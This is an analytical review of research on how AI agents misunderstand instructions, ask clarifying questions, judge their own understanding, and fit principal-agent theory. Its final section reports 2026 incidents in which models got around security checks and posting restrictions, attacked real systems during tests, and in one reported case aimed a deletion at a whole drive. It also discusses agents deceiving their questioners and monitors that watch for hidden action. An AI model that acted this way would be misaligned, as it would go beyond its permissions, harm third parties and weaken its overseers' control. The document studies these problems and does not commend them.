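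Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model could often do the task, but it tended not to recover once it had made a mistake. The researchers found that models proposed full answers too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. The models also wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions that they could confuse with what the user had said.

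GPT-4o scored 93 on four of the tasks when it received the full instruction at once and 59 when the instruction came in pieces. Two simple remedies recovered part of the difference. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the score to 77, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised the score to 65.

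In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put less of the blame on the model. They argue that guessing early is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and punishes evasion. The simulated user also never says that a guess is wrong, and the model may treat the next piece of information as a sign that its guess was right. People, too, treat a relevant next turn as acceptance, so a model that answered "three hours" and was then told about something else might reasonably treat its answer as accepted.

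Liu, Zhu and colleagues also claim that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to recover the user's intent. That may be true halfway through, but in Laban and Hayashi's experiment the conversation contained all the information by the end, and the same pieces were nearly always enough when given all at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues' own remedy also relies on information already in the conversation. They put a second model, the mediator, between user and assistant to rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction. It follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, such as that a user who has not approved a solution is not satisfied with it. They report that this substantially reduced the loss for several models, including GPT-5.2.

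Some newer models still have this difficulty, which is common but does not seem inevitable. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose models included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports relative drops in performance of up to about 30% when the user's wishes changed during the conversation. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code and then revised it at a user's request over eight turns. By the end, 40% to 73% of the tasks had lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents, found at least one that kept nearly all of its performance when a question was spread over several turns.

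### Agents with incomplete instructions

In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, the model eventually received the missing information whether or not it asked. An agent that works alone may never get it unless it asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database query tasks. Each task had three to five deliberate gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how quick. The agents could use a tool to ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

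| Task and model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
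| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

An agent succeeded if at least one of its three attempts was right. The drop is so large partly because an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. If Claude Opus 4.6 independently had a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would find all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. This is close to the 39% it achieved on databases, where its judgment was mediocre rather than absent. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, whereas a guess about the drafts would usually be right.

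The agents could rarely have asked everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database task's description but could not look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look. People have the same problem. The colleague may not know there is anything to ask until opening the folder and finding two versions marked "final".

Trinh and colleagues found that agents failed for different reasons. Some were confident in wrong beliefs, like the agent that puts *p* at 0.99. Others recognised their uncertainty but made the mistake anyway. According to the calculation, these uncertain agents should have asked, so better probability estimates alone would not help them.

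The newest models do considerably better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to write the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra delivered working software for 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 for 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 60%.

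Li and colleagues measured how much asking questions helped by testing two weaker models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects when it could not ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed more than half of the gap between the other two conditions, but the agents still didn't learn everything they needed. Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models got it wrong in only about 3% to 6% of cases, so unasked or incomplete questions probably did more damage than misunderstood answers. But the simulated client knew every requirement and never lost patience, which can't be expected of most real clients.

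Sometimes the principal doesn't know the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements users added later from the project itself. In one of the paper's examples, customers' payments keep timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a way to retry them. The records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, but the owner doesn't know this and so can't warn the agent. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

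The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind. Eight leading models met every requirement in 61% to 83% of the tasks when they had the full specification, but in 3% to 28% when they had only the owner's partial instruction. They met more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner needed than when they followed it literally. Even so, agents often didn't use the evidence they had. In 21 of 100 failures examined, the agent had run a test that showed the problem but never changed the code to fix it.

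An agent can also check without asking. Before it deletes the drafts, it could look at the editing history and see that Maria changed one that morning. This takes almost no effort and may raise or lower *p* enough to make a question unnecessary.

### Shared shorthand

People who work together need to check less over time because they develop names, such as "the ice skater", for things they have already identified. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, tested whether models that take both images and text do the same. In their version of the figure-matching experiment, a speaker described images to a listener over six rounds, and the model had access to the whole earlier conversation.

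As a listener, GPT-4 improved much as people do, so it could follow a partner whose descriptions were getting shorter. Other models improved less, or only in simplified versions of the game. As speakers, the models did not shorten their descriptions as people do without being told to, and telling them to helped only somewhat. These models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

For an office agent, following a principal's shorthand is probably more important than inventing its own. After a few weeks, "the old drafts" could reliably mean superseded versions of the annual report, and the agent would have less reason to ask. But this only works if the agent still has a record of the agreed meaning. Hua and Artzi's models kept the whole conversation, while an agent whose software condenses long sessions might lose that record, just as Yue's agent apparently lost its instruction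 to ask for confirmation.

### Why models answer instead of asking

Part of the explanation seems to be the way developers train models to please people. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. In the first, the model imitated example conversations, which had no clear effect on how well it agreed with people about when to ask, follow up or acknowledge. In the second, it learned to favour the higher-rated of two answers, and its agreement with people fell as this training went on. A possible reason is that about 14% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones.

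That difference is modest, and AI-generated ratings from 2023 may be a poor guide to how companies train models now. However, the researchers saw a similar decline in other models trained on ratings from people. We would also expect this decline if raters judge one reply at a time. A rater who sees the agent delete the right drafts will probably prefer that to a question, because a question looks incomplete and the rater never sees when the same guess goes wrong.

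*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that judges a reply by what happens next. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a user's message, perhaps a complete answer and a question.
2. A simulated user continues the conversation from each one.
3. A scoring function rates each whole conversation by how well it served the user's goal.
4. Training makes the replies that led to better conversations more likely.

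With the figures from the drafts example, step 3 would give guessing an average loss of 10 and asking a loss of 2, so the model would learn to ask. The method depends heavily on the simulated user. If that user always answers patiently and precisely, the loss for asking will be too low, and the model may learn to ask too many questions.

### The cost of too many questions

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to ask more questions, but this can easily go wrong. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the 28% for people. Clarifying questions rose from none to about 1%, but their timing agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict. In the RIFTS study, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues got better results by telling a small model to ask only when their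 forecasting network predicted that a question was needed. Its accuracy reached 54%, more than twice that of the larger models without this help. But the researchers had built the test with the same kind of network, so the score is weak evidence of whether users would welcome the questions.

Asking five questions, at a loss of 2 each, would be as bad for the manager as guessing, which the agent expects to lose 10. Even one question is worse than guessing when the agent has good reason to be confident. If it is right 99% of the time and gets 50 such instructions a day, asking one question about each would lose 100 a day, while mistakes from guessing would lose 50 on average.

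Researchers have therefore begun to penalise unnecessary questions. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps that an agent asks about (recall) with the share of its questions that are relevant (precision):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asked 50 questions to find four out of five gaps would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and would score only 14.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters was trained with a score of this kind as the reward. It became better at both asking questions and completing the tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise describes rewarding a model for useful questions about software, in the hope of reducing the burden on users. *ClarEval* (2026) scores agents higher for asking one precise question than for asking ten vague ones.

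These scores weight all gaps and all questions equally, but the manager would not. Asking whether to delete Maria's version is worth an interruption, while asking what to call the archive folder usually isn't. To judge which questions to ask, an agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter to this particular manager.

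## Do people notice when an AI system has misunderstood them?

If an agent doesn't ask what its principal means, the principal has to notice any misunderstanding. People often miss misunderstandings with one another, as the crossed chats showed, but they can test a new colleague with a few questions. Suppose a manager asks a new colleague what makes a draft "old" and gets a sensible definition, then points to a few files and the colleague correctly says whether each one is old. Most managers would then let the colleague clear out the folder alone. An AI agent might give the same answers, but it is less clear how much they would show about its understanding.

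### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short tests work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one to spot the mistake.

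They use the word "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that people answer correctly only if they have understood the concept. Suppose people interpret "old draft" in only three ways: a file that a later version has replaced (the correct reading), a file dated before June, or a file with "draft" in its name. The manager asks whether a July file called "report v3", which version 4 has replaced, is an old draft. Only a colleague with the correct reading will say yes, so this single question is a keystone.

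The argument breaks down for a system that can go wrong in ways that no person would. Suppose an agent misjudges 20% of files, and nothing about a file shows in advance whether it will be one of them. The probability that the agent passes five questions is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The manager would need 14 questions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If the agent misjudged only 5% of files, the manager would need 59. The questions would also have to resemble the real work, since the agent might fail only on kinds of file the manager didn't think to include.

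An AI system can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *Beyond accuracy* describes a trial of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment that ran each model three times. Several models made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run, so anyone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

### Defining a concept and using it

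Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, for cases where a model correctly answers the questions meant to test its understanding of a concept but still has the concept wrong. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the error when asked. A person might write a bad rhyme, but would rarely do so if they could easily explain the scheme and see the error.

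To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task that involved using the same concepts.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
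| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating examples, getting 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, getting 62% wrong. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. The stricter keystone is close to what the manager did with the new colleague, so this result suggests that pointing to a few more files would not have helped much with these models.

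*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The post also complains that the researchers doubled their error rates to make the numbers bigger. They did double the classification rate so that 1 would mean guessing, which is why the paper has 0.55 where the table above has 28%. But the post halves all three rates. According to the paper, only classification was scaled, so 40% seems to be the right figure for the other two tasks.

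The lack of a human baseline is the more serious problem. Some tasks required models to invent a game that met several conditions, such as having no number appear twice in the table of payoffs. A person who understood the concept might still slip up on that. In the psychology tasks, models judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a certain bias, and the "right" answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't show how often people would fail the tasks.

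People can misunderstand text too. According to *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, people did reasonably well on a tricky reading test when they could look back at the text, but their accuracy fell below that of a range of models when the researchers made rereading harder. GPT-5 and o1-mini made no mistakes on this test.

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran two tests that need no human judges, because they check whether a model's responses are consistent with each other. In the first, a model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In the second, a model wrote new questions about a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about how two people are related if the father of one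 and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but did not grade that answer as correct. On this test, o3-mini was inconsistent in about 33% of cases, slightly more than the average for all the models.

The reasoning models of early 2025 were better at one of these tests and no better at the other. GPT-5's perfect score on the reading test is encouraging, but that test didn't ask models to define a concept and then use it. The 2026 models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested still did much better when asked directly about a word's meaning than when they had to apply it without being prompted. A similar gap between defining a concept and using it may therefore remain, though the 2025 rates are a poor guide to its present size.

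### What people expect after one good answer

People usually see an AI system do one thing well and infer what else it can do, rather than testing it systematically. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, point out that this can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give A only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. But they assume B can do all three. If they give B equal numbers of each, it gets a third of its questions wrong, even though it can do everything A can.

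To study these assumptions, the researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. People then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

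Some of the inferences people made about Llama 2 were reasonable but wrong. People who saw it keep track of three footballers as they swapped positions expected it to solve another puzzle with the same names and different positions, but it did not. The model also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. A person who could answer the question about Hume would be very unlikely to get the other one wrong.

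The researchers trained a small network to predict people's estimates, and used its predictions to score eight models:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer. A high α means that misplaced trust is costly. When α was 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever success is more likely than not, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. When α was 99, for a user who wants to be 99% sure, it had the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

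The ranking at 99% depends on very small differences, since the researchers' adjusted scores ran only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. Because mistakes carry so much weight at this level, each score is close to the average of 1 − *b* on the questions that the model got wrong. People would therefore have given every one of these models, weak or strong, a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

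### Mistakes on easy tasks

The calculation with five questions was too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumed that an agent's mistakes follow no pattern. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable, and asked people how hard the questions were. The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people considered hard, so a user's sense of difficulty gave some indication of where a model would go wrong.

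However, users couldn't use it to decide when to stop checking answers. Models that solved very hard problems still failed some very easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was the easier science questions, on which GPT-4 made almost no mistakes. The researchers describe the frustration of a user who has seen a model add enormous numbers and then sees it fail at "Add 3913 and 92", when "3913 + 92 =" would have worked.

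The models' mistakes also became harder to notice. Early models often produced something that was not an answer at all, while later models, trained to follow instructions, gave plausible wrong answers instead. In a second study, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy sums or to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, but in the other areas they were unreliable at catching mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. The manager's folder is probably more like those other areas, because checking whether a draft is superseded means opening it and comparing it with the later version.

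The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were selected, they show that the problem still existed then, but not how common it was. All of these models are now old.

### Confidence that users can't see

A model often has some information about whether its answer is right, but users may never see it. When a model chooses among answers, it gives each one a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who read the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

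The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", so the researchers worked out what would happen if models used this phrase only when they gave their answer a low probability. People's judgements of which answers to trust improved considerably, but their own answers to the questions did not, because they knew when to doubt the model but still didn't know the right answer. These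 participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Someone who knows the material better, as a manager knows the team's drafts better than these participants knew physics, might do better.

More recent figures suggest a limit to what clearer wording can achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of models' confidence on factual questions and finds AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones. A model may be less able to judge whether it has understood what "old" means to a particular manager than whether it has a fact right, because the manager's meaning depends on information the model may not have.

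### People invent reasons too

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, point out that we can't inspect a colleague's brain either. Asking the colleague for reasons tells us less than we might suppose, because people confabulate. They have no access to much of what goes on in their minds, so they make up plausible reasons afterwards without meaning to mislead anyone.

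Chater and Myers argue that people can still trust one another because they challenge these reasons, ask what would follow if something were different, and check whether the answers stay consistent over time. Chater and Myers recommend treating AI systems the same way. The manager could ask the agent what it would do with a file that Maria had edited that morning, ask why it wants to delete another, and object if the answer conflicts with what it said last week.

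This advice is good but has a limit. A long record of correct work is evidence of reliability even if nobody understands how the agent produced it. After 59 correct decisions on a representative set of files, the manager can be fairly sure that the error rate is below 5%. But that record applies only to the system that was tested. A colleague is the same person in June as in March, while the developer may have replaced the model behind the agent.

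Checks for consistency can also miss a misunderstanding that is itself consistent. An agent that always takes "old" to mean "dated before June" will give the same answers every week. The manager would probably catch this mistake in a colleague, because it is familiar and one question about a July draft would expose it. So probing works well on people partly because the questioner knows which mistakes to look for. A model may also be consistent under one kind of questioning but not another, as when o3-mini recognised its own examples but disagreed with its own grades.

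Chater and Myers recognise part of this problem. They say that people can trust one another partly because they have similar minds and bodies, and that the reasons a person gives are a better guide to their thinking than the reasons a model gives are to its computation. They also warn that a system might pass every check and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its questioner. Their method could catch a careless deceiver, but a careful one would keep its answers consistent, so greater consistency would not show that a system was honest.

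### Does a model's account of itself come from inside it?

Asking a model for its reasons may be of limited use, because its answer may not depend on what actually happened inside it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own altruism exceeded their measured behaviour by 11.9 percentage points on average, and that three-quarters of the models overstated it. The chain of reasoning that many current models write out before they answer may not be a reliable record of how they reached the answer either. One view quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) is that much of this text is useless and can be removed.

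An accurate description isn't enough to settle the matter. A model may say correctly that it is a neural network because its training text said so, without examining anything in itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether a model's report would change if someone changed the state it was supposed to describe. The experiments, carried out at Anthropic on its Claude models in 2025, worked like this:

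1. Record the model's internal activity when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "dust". Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern for "dust".
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern for "dust" to its activity while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the model says that it detects a thought, identifies the word, and reports the detection before it mentions the word.

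The last condition matters because a model that had already started talking about dust could draw the conclusion from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it was not just becoming more agreeable.

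This is fairly strong evidence that some of the model's reports depended on the states they described. But most of the time, the model missed the injection or failed in some other way. In one case, when the injected word was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful reports contained details the experiment couldn't verify, such as how the thought felt.

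Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a colleague "did you mean to do that?". He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant the word. This second answer was still false, because the model had not chosen the word, and it resembles the sincere but invented reasons that Chater and Myers describe in people.

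These experiments used single words, artificial conditions and models that are now more than a year old, and Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable. The experiments don't show whether a model can report how it has interpreted an instruction. If the manager asks, "Did you take 'clear out' to mean archive?", the agent's "yes" may reflect the interpretation it will act on, or it may only be a likely reply.

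The manager can avoid relying on that reply by asking for a list of the files and what will happen to each, and having the software do only what is on the list. If Maria's version is marked for deletion, the manager can see the mistake without knowing why the agent made it. But if the list has 2,000 files, the manager may not read far enough to find the mistake.

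## Does understanding a principal make an agent trustworthy?

A manager who read all 2,000 entries in the agent's list of files would hardly need to trust the agent, but delegation saves work only if the manager can leave most of the list unread. If the manager were certain that the agent had understood "clear out the old drafts", that might be enough to justify trusting it, depending on what makes delegation go wrong. Economists have long studied this question in delegation between people.

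### Unequal information

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when an agent acting for a principal may not do what the principal wants. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that aligning an AI system with human values is a principal-agent problem, and that solving it robustly requires language. In one of his examples, a mechanic tells a car owner that several parts need replacing. The mechanic may want to sell unneeded parts, but can deceive the owner only because the owner can't tell which parts are worn.

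In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure, so they too are mainly problems of unequal information.
3. Solving such a problem requires a way to transfer information, and a more complex problem requires a richer one.
4. Language is a uniquely rich way to transfer information.
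5. Robust value alignment therefore requires language.

Information can be unequal in several ways. The colleague who clears out the drafts may know that he has never used the archive software (hidden knowledge), or may delete files while nobody is looking (hidden action). Or he and the manager may both know that the manager said "archive", but no third party can verify it, so the colleague can deny it.

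LaCroix supports the first premise by comparing cases where the two parties' values do or don't match and their information is or isn't equal. Matching values don't prevent trouble if information is unequal. Suppose the principal picks a number and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing but will usually lose. But if both have full information, he argues, even conflicting values cause no trouble. He relies on a result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, that a fully informed principal could write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done. For example, an owner who can see which parts are worn can refuse to pay for work on any others.

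The premise about language rests on people's ability to combine familiar words into an unlimited number of new messages. The colleague can follow "archive the superseded drafts, except the ones Maria changed this week" even if the manager has never said it before. An agent could instead try to infer what the manager wants by watching what they do. LaCroix objects that many different goals would explain the same behaviour. A manager who archives five drafts by hand, for example, may want to save space or to hide old mistakes. LaCroix adds that people don't always act in their own best interests, and that watching takes too long when the stakes are high.

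He also points out that people already raise children, who are agents with human-level intelligence and may not share their parents' values, and that children's moral judgement develops alongside their language. This suggests the two may be linked, but much else develops in children at the same age.

### What a contract needs besides information

The claim about contracts is the weakest part of the argument. A contract changes what agents do only if they want what it offers or fear what it threatens, and if somebody can enforce it. A shopkeeper may know exactly what a robber wants and see everything he does, yet be unable to stop him. It is also unclear what a manager could offer an AI agent, which earns no wages. The manager can shut it down and its developer can retrain it, but knowledge alone does not give them those powers.

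LaCroix concedes much of this. He writes that contracts must include adequate incentives or penalties, that information alone cannot cause action, and that the economic model is idealised. If so, conflicting values can cause problems even when nothing is hidden, so the first premise is too strong.

LaCroix's conclusion may hold in a weaker form. As the guessing game shows, even an agent with the best intentions has to find out what the manager wants, and many instructions can only be given in language. The manager could give others by dragging the files into a folder. LaCroix deliberately lets the meaning of "robust" depend on the stakes, so it is hard to say which cases would refute his claim. He does not claim that language is enough, and people who share a language often disagree about what they value.

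LaCroix also describes a possible trap, in which developers build a system they can't control before they can align it. This could happen if alignment requires language and if, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014, a machine with a full command of language would be able to do nearly everything else people can do, or would be very close to it. LaCroix notes that Bostrom may be wrong. Today's language models follow detailed instructions, and developers have still been able to pause them, which is some evidence that the trap is avoidable. LaCroix might not accept this evidence, because he argued in 2022 that language models only reproduce correlations and are not really linguistic.

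### Knowing what was meant and doing something else

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two principal-agent problems. One is between the sponsor of an AI project and its human developers, who respond to ordinary management. The other is between the project and the system it builds. Bostrom imagines a highly intelligent system that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The system may understand that its programmers did not mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

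*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a cruder device, the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever outcome its user specifies very likely. As a safety measure, it treats any future in which the user presses a regret button as extremely undesirable. Something goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, and a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. The Outcome Pump does not understand what its user wants. If Bostrom is right, a more intelligent device that did understand would not necessarily be safer, because a system uses what it knows to pursue whatever goal it has, as a con artist uses an understanding of the victim's wishes to cheat them.

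Some critics replied that a system too confused to understand "make people happy" would also be too confused to be dangerous. That may be true, but the system in Bostrom's example isn't confused. A better reply is that developers should make "do what we mean" the goal. A decade ago, the standard objection was that programmers would have to write this goal into a system before the system was intelligent enough to understand it or help them write it.

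That objection applies less well to language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions. But training rewards behaviour, and two different goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent that aims to do what the manager wants and one that aims to leave the manager satisfied on Friday will act alike whenever the manager can check the result. Understanding the manager better helps each agent pursue its own goal. An agent could therefore understand what the manager wants and still do something else, but this argument does not establish how often that happens.

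### Three kinds of failure in 2026

Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in July 2026 describe several cases in which their models did things they should not have. The cases differ in what the models had understood.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to a misread instruction. An internal model that works on its own for long periods had to improve the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It posted them publicly instead, as the benchmark's own instructions required. It apparently gave priority to the wrong instruction, but a misreading doesn't explain why it also spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to prevent such a post.

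A possible second example is *CRITICAL BUG*, an unconfirmed post on Google's developer forum. A user reports telling a coding agent to delete the working folders it had created in that session, and says the agent got their location wrong and aimed the deletion at the whole hard drive. If so, the agent may have understood the request but made a mistake in carrying it out. An agent may also forget a limit, as Yue thought hers had, even if it understood the limit at first. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs until it trained them to do better.

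Models can also understand a task but be wrong about where they are. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a piece of information. The models' instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access. This was false because common ground had broken down between people. Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other, so the models could reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to the real systems of one of three organisations.

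The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that what it was about to do would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its grounds was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Its harmful software ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer model, used only for internal research, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.
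- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

So Mythos 5 was mistaken about its situation, while Opus 4.7 was at best partly mistaken. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

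In another case from OpenAI, a model exceeded a limit it had plainly understood. While working on a problem, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a security check blocked the attempt, the model found a way round it. It openly described what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Explaining the limit more clearly would not have helped, because the model had described the limit correctly.

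This last case comes closest to what Bostrom had in mind, though the model showed no sign of a secret goal. It was trying to do the task it had been given, and treated the limit as an obstacle. If we count every act of disobedience as a misunderstanding, then "an agent that understands its principal is trustworthy" becomes true by definition, and the manager learns nothing from it. The same problem arises if someone objects that the model must have misunderstood OpenAI, since anyone who understood OpenAI would know that the limit mattered more than the solution.

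Both companies were reporting on their own products and chose which cases to describe in detail. Their reports show that these failures occur but don't measure how common they are. Anthropic judges its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

They also suggest that no single remedy is enough. A clarifying question might have shown the model which posting instruction to follow. The models in Anthropic's tests needed correct information about their surroundings, and asking would have helped only if somebody had checked the connection before answering. OpenAI built a monitor for cases where a model understands a limit and ignores it. The monitor examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. When the company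 replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. In LaCroix's terms, the monitor reduces hidden action. It can also pause the model, which an observer with the same information might be unable to do.

### Reports from an agent with different interests

Most managers have no such monitor and rely partly on what the agent tells them. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender and a receiver with different interests may be unable to share precise information, even though both understand every word.

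Suppose clearing the drafts could take anything from 0 to 10 days, with every length equally likely, and only the colleague knows how long it will take. The manager wants to allow exactly the time needed, while the colleague wants one day more. For each of them, the loss is the square of the difference between the time allowed and the time they want.

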